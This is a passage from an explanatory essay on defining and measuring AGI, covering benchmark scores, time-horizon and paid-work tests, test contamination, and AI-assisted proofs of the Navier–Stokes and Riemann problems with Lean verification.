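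The test leaves out physical skills and specialist know-how, so a machine could score 100 per cent and still not satisfy OpenAI's charter. It is also harder than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 per cent represents someone highly proficient in every area tested. Many graduates would presumably lose points on calculus or musical judgment.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but don't set fixed questions, and anyone can test a system by hand and publish an estimate. But in August 2026 the definition's official page, which Hendrycks and colleagues maintain, still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected GPT-5.4 in a good harness to do better, especially on memory, but doubted that it would get full marks. Astra has no official profile. That doesn't count against it, and Diario TI credits AGI Society's review of the model with clearly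 distinguishing a missing test from a failed one.

### What an average can hide

GPT-5 fell 43 points short of 100, and 10 of those points were for memory storage. A successor could gain the other 33 and reach 90 per cent without being able to remember anything from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example. They compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total.

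The choice of threshold matters for the same reason. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, ask when a company will release a model that scores above 95 per cent. A system with no memory storage can't get past 90, so a model would need more than half of the memory points to qualify. Khoja, who worked on the definition, gives such a release an even chance by the end of 2028. He thinks ordinary engineering will fill most of the other gaps, but that memory needs a breakthrough about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models.

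Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, would change the arithmetic. Take a machine that scores 100 on one ability and 0 on another. Its ordinary average is 50, the same as that of a machine with 50 on both. The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, is 0 for the first machine and 50 for the second. Both are members of a family:

```
M(p) = ( (s1^p + s2^p + ... + s10^p) / 10 ) ^ (1/p)

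p = 1        ordinary average
p close to 0 geometric mean
p = -1       harmonic mean, which is stricter still
```

Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from -1 to 1. GPT-4 then gets 7 per cent and GPT-5 gets 24. (He used the first version of the profile, in which GPT-5's total was 58.)

The idea is reasonable, but these figures depend heavily on whether the tester scores the weakest ability as zero or slightly above zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. If he had replaced the zero for memory storage with 1 per cent, it would have been about 39. He also imagines a successor that scores 30 per cent on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its ordinary average would rise by only 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

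The forum post *A bad definition of AGI* (2025) objects that GPT-5 scored zero for memory because the testers didn't let it use external tools. Hendrycks and colleagues count using such tools among "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a missing one, for example by searching a database or rereading a very long input because it can't remember. The post replies that writing out reasoning step by step, which the testers allowed, is also a contortion because it uses skill with words to make up for weak logic.

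Hendrycks and colleagues treat memory differently for a practical reason. Rereading everything takes more and more computation, and it breaks down when a job lasts weeks. That justifies giving a system that relies on notes a low mark for long jobs, but not a zero for remembering a grocery list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, finds a related gap in the definition, which doesn't state whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. The owner of the shop would learn more from two columns of scores, one with notes and one without, than from either alone.

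### Conversation, office tasks and hours

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a clear pass on the oldest test of artificial intelligence. Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of young person, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, so they were right 27 per cent of the time. Turing had predicted that by about the year 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

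Without the instructions about whom to play, GPT-4.5 fooled the judges only 36 per cent of the time, so much of its success depended on the researchers' prompt. Five minutes of small talk also covers very few of the things people do. The result shows mainly that imitating a person in a short conversation is easier than doing most of the jobs on Nilsson's list.

Testers have since moved towards testing models on paid work. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped three tests that the best models had largely mastered and added others, including tests of economically useful work. The best-known test of this kind is OpenAI's GDPval (2025). Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then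 compared a model's result with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did at least as well as the expert on 47.6 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-5 on 38.8 per cent. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2.

These figures count ties in the model's favour, so a model as good as the experts would score above 50 per cent. If judges compared two equally good workers on 100 tasks and called 20 of them ties, each worker would win 40 and so do "at least as well" as the other on 60.

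Business Standard reports three of OpenAI's own scores for Astra. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7 per cent and taken 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of many steps. These scores are high for work that a person recently had to supervise throughout, but Astra still leaves much of it undone. Without human scores on the same tasks, we can't tell whether Astra outperforms anyone.

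The non-profit METR instead measures how long a task a model can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. A horizon of 12 hours refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, and the model may need much less time.

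In METR's figures for 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview has one of at least 16. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so the test can no longer reliably measure the latest models.

Half the time isn't good enough for most jobs. In Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article about GPT-6, Hu Zhe points out that raising the required reliability from 50 to 80 per cent cuts the horizon from 12 hours to 70 minutes. The 12 hours are probably METR's figure for Opus 4.6. The curve that METR fits has roughly this form:

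```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^b)

t = time a skilled person needs for the task
T = the 50% horizon
```

With T at 720 minutes and a success rate of 80 per cent at 70 minutes, b is about 0.59. If the curve held everywhere, the same model would complete about a third of the tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, but its 95 per cent horizon would be only about five minutes. Both results are extrapolations, and the second is especially uncertain because a few faulty test items would be enough to distort it. Still, they explain how one person can think a model is capable of a week-long project while another thinks the same model needs close supervision.

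### Machines doing paid work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on whole projects that freelancers had already done for money. The 240 projects include product animations, architectural plans and small video games, and they took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. Manus, the best agent, produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of the projects, and GPT-5 did so on 1.7 per cent.

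In the autumn of 2025, GPT-5 had 57 per cent of a well-educated adult's abilities by one measure, matched or beat a professional on 38.8 per cent of office tasks by another, and could do 1.7 per cent of freelance projects. The last figure is now out of date because models have improved a great deal since, but the size of the gap between measurements of the same model in the same season is still interesting.

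Another approach is to have an agent run a business. Hu describes a small San Francisco shop that an AI ran on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months. The loss doesn't prove much, because many new shops run by people also lose money, and there was no second shop for comparison. The unpaid rent and the leave are better evidence. An ordinary manager knows without being told that the shop needs enough staff to stay open.

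Todd had listed weaknesses of this kind in early 2026. He wrote that the models of the time were worse than almost anyone at jobs lasting more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and at dealing with people trying to cheat them. Part of that list quickly became outdated. Hu credits GPT-6 with working for days on tasks that span several trades.

Evidence from companies is harder to interpret. Hu mentions a European Central Bank survey in which firms that used AI heavily were more likely than others to be hiring. He also reports that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than expected. Neither finding measures what the machines can do. Growing firms may be quicker to buy AI, and firms may stop hiring beginners because they expect machines to do that work later. The charter requires machines to outperform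 people, which could happen years before employers act on it, or while employers hire more people to use the machines.

### Why tests and work disagree

A person's test score is evidence of abilities that the test didn't cover. Krakauer notes that when people take a varied set of mental tests, a single underlying factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in their scores. He did the same analysis for 19 language models on five tests, and one factor accounted for 90 per cent. On the face of it, a model's score on one test should be an even better guide to its other abilities than a person's.

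But the models aren't a random sample. Later models are better at nearly everything, the models learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers work to raise scores on tests they know about. Any of these would make the scores rise together. In a similar analysis, the share fell to 64 per cent among the four newest models, though Krakauer warns that four models are too few to support a conclusion.

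The third of those causes overlaps with contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test material or something close to it. A model that has seen the questions can answer from memory. University of Sydney (2026) compares developers who tune their models to a leaderboard with students cramming for an exam, though it adds that students usually learn something from cramming. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions or asking similar new ones. If the machine in the repair shop sorts 90 of 100 published tickets correctly but only 70 when somebody changes the names, dates and brands, about 20 points came from recognizing the tickets. This check doesn't catch a developer who has trained the model on thousands of new tickets in the same format. Ng's remedy is better for that case, because a judge makes up the task and keeps it secret.

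Some test items are also broken. One sample question for visual memory in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper is about who took credit for a piece of magic in the film *Wicked*. The system is supposed to have watched the film, but one that had only read the plot could answer. Broken items can also lower scores, because a correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. If a tenth of the key is wrong, a perfect mathematician will score only about 90 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. That score would be hard to reach if many of the answers in the key were wrong.

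The selection of tasks probably matters more than either of these. A test needs tasks that somebody can write down, hand over complete and mark within a reasonable time, which favours a legal brief over a quarrel with a landlord. GDPval gives the model a description and the necessary files for each task, and the model delivers its result once. The Remote Labor Index also supplies a description and files, but its projects are longer, involve drawings, sound and video, and must each satisfy a client as a whole. A model that writes excellent text but can't check its own animation will do well on GDPval and badly on the Remote Labor Index.

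Errors also accumulate over longer work. If a machine gets 98 per cent of tickets right, handles fifty a day and makes errors independently, it will get through only about one day in three without a mistake (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). The clerk makes mistakes too, but he often notices them, or corrects them when a customer complains. Most tests don't measure this kind of recovery, even though whether a machine's errors matter depends on how many it catches.

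The last cause is unstated context. Whoever writes a test works out in advance what the machine needs to know. The clerk at the counter has to know that a certain customer always pays late, that the supplier closes in August and that the owner says "soon" when she means today. Nobody would think to put some of this in a prompt, because the people who know it have forgotten learning it. The evidence from paid work therefore also bears on the instruction definition. A machine that lacks context could still do the job if it were good at picking context up, so a good part of the gap between performance on tests and at work may be a gap in learning.

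### The case for counting tasks

The task definition is still defensible. We know about the gap only because people counted tasks, first in tests and then in real projects. An opponent can check the claim that a machine can do most paid work by choosing her own tasks, without any theory of how the machine works. Hendrycks and colleagues invite people to do this and to publish their own scores. Two people who disagree over whether GPT-5 deserves 57 or 62 points can at least find the item they score differently.

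Task definitions also focus on what most people care about. Whether the clerk keeps his job depends on what the machine does and what it costs, not on whether it learned from a manual or from a million labelled tickets. Todd draws the line at the human level because a machine with a narrower range than ours remains a tool that makes people more productive, whereas one that can do almost everything we can is more like an addition to the workforce.

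That argument supports some task definitions better than others. Hendrycks and colleagues don't define AGI by economic value, because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for machines that do almost every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks. Replacement AI is the relevant concept for someone worried about wages, who can ignore the ten abilities. Wages don't matter to the question of whether a machine has a mind as versatile as ours. The charter combines the two interests, which may be why people on both sides quote it.

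Even a very good test can't cover everything that "general" implies. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the word probably means there will never be a single test for AGI. Rebecca Johnson went further and called AGI "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". She overstates the problem a little, because a definition can be useful even when its boundaries are unclear. A machine that failed 98 per cent of freelance projects, for example, was not doing most economically valuable work on any reading of that phrase. When scores are high, though, whether a machine counts as AGI depends on what the testers left out.

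### Where the skill came from

As with the owner's 200 old tickets, a score also doesn't show how the machine got the skill. In Krakauer's account, Chollet objects that a developer can use enough training data to make a system skilled without giving it any general ability to reason. Krakauer also describes a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who conclude that test results are evidence of a model's "achievement" but not of its intelligence. They compare this achievement to what psychologists call crystallized ability, the knowledge and practised skill a person has built up, rather than to the ability to deal with something new.

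We seldom need to distinguish a person's skill from her ability to learn. Someone who does well in accountancy exams must have learned accountancy in a few years from ordinary teaching, so her marks are good evidence that she can learn the next set of tax rules. A model may get the same marks after training on more accounts than anyone could read in a lifetime, so we can't infer from them what it will do when the rules change.

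A defender of the task definition can answer that the developer will retrain the model. If a company updated its model every month for each job that had changed, customers would always have a machine that did the work, and it would be an AGI by the charter's standard. It would not be one under the instruction definition, because the learning takes place at the company and depends on people who prepare the data. The two sides would then disagree about whether the developer's staff are part of the system.

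That arrangement only works for jobs that many customers share. A developer could profit from collecting thousands of examples of a new tax form, but not of how one repair shop deals with pumps. If most paid work depends on such local knowledge, no machine will satisfy the charter until it can learn from the people it works with, and the task definition will in practice require much of what the instruction definition does. But if most work requires little local knowledge beyond skills that are the same everywhere, a machine could do most of the world's work and still be bad at learning from instruction.

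## Reported discoveries as evidence of new knowledge

A machine could do most of the world's paid work without discovering anything people didn't already know, and so fail to meet the knowledge definition. Advocates of this definition long had little besides theory to support it, but in 2026 AI companies reported a series of discoveries, mostly in mathematics, and at least one has survived very close checking.

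### Can a machine originate anything?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If that is true of computers in general, anything new in a machine's output should be credited to the programmer.

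Turing answered her in his 1950 paper. He responded to the claim that machines never do anything really new by asking how a person could be certain that his own original work hadn't grown from what others had taught him. He also rejected the claim that machines never surprise us, saying that they often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly. Machines can also surprise us because knowing some facts doesn't mean knowing everything that follows from them, though people tend to assume it does. Somebody who knows the rules of arithmetic, for example, doesn't automatically know whether a particular forty-digit number is prime. Similarly, a programmer can write every instruction a machine follows and still learn something from the result.

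Nobody writes out a language model's behaviour as a list of orders, so Lovelace's objection applies to it less directly. A modern version of the objection still has some force, because developers train a model on so much text that its apparent discovery may be something a person once published in an obscure journal.

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished two senses of "new" in *The Creative Mind* (1990). An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A child who works out for herself why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has had a psychologically creative idea, but not a historically creative one, because people have known the proof for more than two thousand years.

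The knowledge definition requires historical creativity. If the repair shop's machine discovers the rattle on a Tuesday, but an engineer in Osaka published the same finding on Monday, then oddly the machine doesn't count as having discovered anything, even though nothing inside it is different. The requirement is useful in practice because a machine can't have copied an answer that nobody had written down.

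### Explanations and lists of behaviour

David Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and essay "Creative Blocks" (2012) instead describe general intelligence as the ability to create new explanations. An explanation is an account of what is there, how it works and why, and a good one is hard to change while still accounting for the same facts. "This rattle comes a few weeks before a bearing fails" is only a prediction. An account of which part has worn down and why it knocks at low speed would let the repairer work out things that were not in the recordings, such as whether a heavy load should stop the noise.

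Deutsch uses the calendar as an example. He had seen the year begin with "19" thousands of times without exception, until one day it began with "20". A program that only extrapolated from those observations would have expected another "19", but anyone who understood calendars knew the year would begin with "20".

He also argues that no list of behaviours can define this ability. Suppose we wanted a program that could explain dark matter, the unseen material that seems to hold galaxies together. To specify the program by its outputs, we would have to list the acceptable explanations, and none would be new because we would have created them ourselves. He adds that a brain cut off from its senses and muscles could go on thinking up explanations without any behaviour.

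This shows that we can't write the answer key in advance, but we may still be able to recognize a good explanation when we see one, as referees at scientific journals try to do. Deutsch seems to accept this. In a public conversation in 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked him whether he would be convinced by a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so, including why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch said he thought he would. So a reported discovery can count as evidence for him, but he would also want to know about the reasoning and the choice of problem.

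### Einstein's problem as a test

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test for which the examiners already know the answer. A developer would train a model only on what people knew in about 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Because the theory would be new to the model, this would test for what Boden calls psychological creativity, on a very hard scientific problem.

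The test is difficult to run properly. Old books often reach us in later editions, and a single footnote or library record from 1920 could reveal the answer. There is also far less text from before 1911 than developers use to train today's models, so a failure might only show that the model was too small. The examiner's questions can also reveal too much. Asking whether gravity might be a bending of space and time gives away most of the theory, and even asking about the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit gives the model a hint about where to look.

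Researchers have built small models of the right kind. A group of economic historians trained the Ranke-4B models, which have 4 billion weights, on texts from before various dates, the earliest being 1913. They wanted to study how people of the time thought. Michael Hla came closer to Hassabis's idea by training a small model on texts from before 1900 and showing it the results of experiments that had puzzled physicists. He reported that it gave a few suggestive answers, including that light comes in definite quantities of energy, but he considered the model too small to reason properly. He had also chosen the experiments with hindsight, and knowing which results matter is a large part of such a discovery.

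### Whether being taught requires creating knowledge

Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that nobody acquires knowledge by absorbing it, whether from observation or from a teacher. The learner makes a guess, looks for faults in it and replaces it if it fails. Deutsch applies this to teaching. A parrot can copy the sounds a lecturer makes, but a student wants the meaning, which she has to guess because she can't observe it and so can't copy it.

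The clerk did this when the owner told him, "Not the pumps, they always want those back." Suppose he could think of three meanings for "they," four for "those," and two ways the new rule might fit with the old exception, which makes 24 possible readings. He chose the one that made the most sense of what he knew about the shop, and he would learn from the next pump whether he was right.

If all learning works like this, a machine that can learn from ordinary teaching already creates knowledge, and the instruction and knowledge definitions apply to the same machines. Hall's machine, which learns from a teacher but never creates anything, could not exist, because it would either be only copying or be creative.

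The argument works well for teaching that has gaps, like the clerk's, which didn't include the finished rule, but less well for complete instructions. An agent that runs a ready-made script from a Skill has very little to guess, and Gemini seems to have translated Kalamang mostly by looking up words and copying patterns. If even looking up a word counts as a conjecture about what the page means, as a strict Popperian could argue, then almost any working program creates knowledge, and the knowledge definition excludes hardly anything.

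The two definitions differ in the word "nobody". The clerk's reading of the remark was new to him, but the owner already had the rule in mind. The tasks also differ greatly in difficulty. Choosing among 24 readings takes less information than five yes-or-no answers provide, and the owner will tell him if he gets it wrong. To find the rattle, he might have to consider 1,000 kinds of noise, 200 parts and 50 possible delays. Choosing among those ten million combinations takes about 23 yes-or-no answers, and no one already knows the truth and can correct him. Real research is usually harder still, because nobody has listed the possibilities.

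Deutsch would probably say this is only a matter of scale. He thinks the ability to create explanations is all or nothing, and that anyone who has it could in principle understand or discover anything that can be understood. Even if he is right, a machine that needed a million years to discover the rattle would be useless to the shop, and no test could distinguish it from one that never would. The convergence also fails in the other direction, since the program that only listens to bearings might make a discovery but can't be taught.

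The definitions agree if we count knowledge that is new only to the machine, and if the teaching leaves the machine something to work out. But most people use the knowledge definition to mean discoveries that are new to everyone, and evidence for those must come from other sources.

### Two problems out of 68

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. The research organisation Epoch AI tried AI on 68 of them with a fixed budget, and the AI solved two. This low score is unusually informative because we know how many attempts failed.

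AI companies usually announce their successes. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* traces the recent run of successes to May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's well-known question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, and mathematicians now call the event "The Drop".

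To solve 706 problems, the model would have had to try about 24,000 if it succeeded as rarely as AI did on Epoch's set, but only about 1,000 if it solved seven out of ten. Neither figure is a serious estimate, since the models, problems and budgets differ. But the published results could look the same in both cases, even though the model would be much more capable in the second.

Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. TNW reports OpenAI's warning that results without such proofs could contain errors. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel uses basic logical axioms to check that a proof has no gaps. The kernel is strict and literal, unlike a language model, and programmers have written versions of it in several programming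 languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

A model can try thousands of bad ideas and waste only computing time, as long as a proof checker such as Lean rejects the faulty proofs. This is close to Popper's picture, with the model supplying guesses and the checker supplying criticism. But the checker can reject only faulty steps, not hopeless approaches or problems that aren't worth solving.

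### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in a finite time, which had been an open question for about 90 years. In the proof's example, a vortex shrinks and spins faster without limit while its total energy stays finite. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. The institute's version contains four statements, and proving any one of them would solve the problem. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI says it has proved two, and its example includes a smooth outside force acting on the fluid.

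International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then set about 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes, and they produced a proof after 88 hours. Another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, which would take one person about 750 years to read without a break.

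People chose the problem, built the harness, and decided to start with easier questions and then use a hundred times as many agents. On 1 September OpenAI also heard a rumour that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University might have solved a Millennium problem. The pair had solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force, and OpenAI has acknowledged that they were first. Alpöge and Buckmaster had themselves started from several years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Even a vague rumour is useful, because it suggests that a problem is within reach and that 10,000 agents may be worth paying for. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, mentions other rumours about the proof's origins and says that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

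When OpenAI announced the proof, no outside mathematician had confirmed it. By late November, Understanding AI was treating the problem as solved, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had announced a stronger result. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a limit on how wrong the formula can be. It concerns the zeta function:

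```
zeta(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...
```

Here s is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum converges only if the real part is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other values. The hypothesis is that every zero of the function lies on the line where the real part is 1/2, apart from some well-understood zeros at -2, -4, -6 and so on. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the formula is off by at most about 1.1 million.

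In August 2026, Claude made progress on a weaker question than the Riemann hypothesis, the share of the zeros that mathematicians can prove to be on the critical line. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 other copies of itself vet the approaches. According to Anthropic, the employee in charge mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Claude searched 54 papers to check that nobody had already found the result, and two of the company's mathematicians then examined the work. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, saw no way for any of these approaches to reach the hypothesis itself.

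OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in which the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. On 20 November, Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. He said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalized version covering a larger family of functions.

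thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes much of Alpöge's account of who did what. Mathematicians had long ago proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, depends on multiplicity, which is how many times over a polynomial equals zero at a given point. Differentiation shows the multiplicity of a polynomial's zeros, but nobody can differentiate a whole number in the same way. Alpöge had found two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work towards a similar situation for whole numbers. There they looked at chains of operations called theta lifts, each of which would imitate multiplicity. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, and Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced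 me".

### Checking 17 million lines

A Lean proof can be valid and still not prove what its author says it does. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. An author can also add an axiom that assumes the difficult part.

Mathematicians therefore checked several things over the following day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof, including two that have been formally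 proved never to accept a false one. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran the check on his own computer, told Eisenstadt and Metz that he had seen at least three other verifications by professional mathematicians (*Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*).

This is stronger evidence of correctness than most published proofs have, but it doesn't show that anyone understands the proof. Alpöge confused matters further by saying that his work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Three days later he said he had been joking and apologized. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that the joke was about the written version and doesn't affect the code.

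The code turned out to contain a lot of unnecessary material. Techno-Science and Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describe several other versions that existed by the end of November.

| Version | Length | State at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean code | 17.4 million lines | Several independent checkers accept it |
| Readable Lean code, by Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic | About 300,000 lines | Passed independent checks |
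| Compact Lean code, by the same group | About 76,000 lines | Passed independent checks |
| Michael Rubinstein's account of the ideas | 265 pages | Incomplete |
| Bartosz Naskręcki's reconstruction | 1,155 pages | No full independent human review |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project's reconstruction | 1,687 pages | No full independent human review |

Claude helped shorten the code, and AI systems did much of the work on the written accounts. Nobody has documented a serious error in the proof. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to further families of functions. That result depends on three outside theorems that the code takes as axioms. Mathematicians still have to check that the code states them correctly, so the extension is unconfirmed.

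### Who deserves the credit

Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Steven Strogatz of Cornell, who compared Alpöge to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Other people contributed too. Alpöge's own timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced in October, and the proof uses areas of number theory that people spent more than a century developing. As of early December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award him the prize. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, pointed out that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

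Alpöge's description is valuable, but it is one man's memory of working with his employer's product, and an experiment could provide better evidence. Anthropic could take three copies of the same model, with no training on anything from after the announcement. It could give the first copy only the problem, the second the problem and Alpöge's two ideas from the simplified setting, and the third all of that plus his later guidance. Comparing their results would measure how much he contributed, just as the instruction gain measures how much a lesson contributed. If only the third copy succeeded, Alpöge, the jockey in Strogatz's comparison, would have been essential. The experiment might cost a great deal. Geekweek's *Wyścig o milion dolarów z AI. Matematycy wątpią w sens dalszej pracy* (2026) quotes researchers who think the original work may have used millions of dollars' worth of computing.

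The knowledge definition needs an answer to this because it is about what the system can produce. If we count Alpöge as part of the system, the discovery is evidence about a mathematician with a powerful tool, and people have long made discoveries with tools. Humans contributed almost nothing to the August result, but it was also a much smaller discovery.

### Whether a proof is an explanation

Maynard told Geekweek that the proof doesn't give him much for now, because he had never doubted the hypothesis. Maksym Radziwill of New York University said mathematics is about understanding why things happen, and a collection of true statements isn't enough. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers told the Associated Press that reading an ordinary paper line by line should leave a mathematician with a deep understanding of why the result is true, but that he didn't yet understand this one.

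By Deutsch's standard, a verified proof could be new knowledge without being a new explanation. It would establish that the zeros are on the line, but a reader might still not understand why they are.

There are reasons to think that this proof contains an explanation. Rubinstein has set out its basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz. A central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. In the simplest case, a whole number divisible by 2^20 is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size, so if a separate argument shows that its size is less than a million, it must be zero. An idea that people can state this briefly is more than a long list of checked steps. If Axiom Math's extension holds up, that will be further evidence, because someone who knows why a result is true can often see where else it should apply.

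Boden's distinction also applies to how new the ideas are. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof used many things that people had already toyed with but never managed to put together. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that, at first glance, he thought Alpöge and Claude's proof was completely different. Both proofs are new to history, but combining familiar ideas is a more modest achievement than inventing a concept, and a first glance at 17 million lines isn't enough to establish which kind of achievement Alpöge and Claude's proof is.

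Unlike Alpöge, who has a proof that he can't yet fully explain, Alessandro Maria Masullo can explain what he is trying to do but hasn't proved the generalized hypothesis. Masullo worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, and he and his former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, released a rival, unfinished 940-page draft on the same day as Alpöge's code. Conrad considered the argument credible and called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to publish a proof that he didn't fully understand. Within about eight hours, however, people using AI models had reported problems in the draft. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* mentions a note on page 522 reminding Masullo to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros.

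### Outside mathematics

The best-known claim from another science is harder to judge. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (enzymes are proteins that drive chemical reactions in living things). The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

Both accounts could be true. The group might have had most of the pieces and Claude might have put them together, or Claude might have restated what the group already believed. To find out which, someone would have to compare what the group had written before consulting Claude with what it knew afterwards. Lean can't check a claim about an enzyme, so a biologist has to test it in a laboratory, and even a successful test wouldn't show who thought of the idea.

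Mathematics may therefore be an unusually favourable field for AI discoveries, because a machine can check whether a proof works quickly and with few resources. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. It is also unclear how far the results apply to models that people can use. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal system, and Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude, so neither discovery is direct evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

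## How the wording of the question moves the forecast date

In October 2023, AI researchers' combined forecast was that machines would take 27 years to be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Researchers in the same survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 24 years. These forecasts were incompatible, because solving a Millennium problem is one of those tasks and can't take longer than doing all of them. Anyone could have noticed this without knowing about AI. The mathematics forecast now also looks badly wrong, since OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about three years after the survey.

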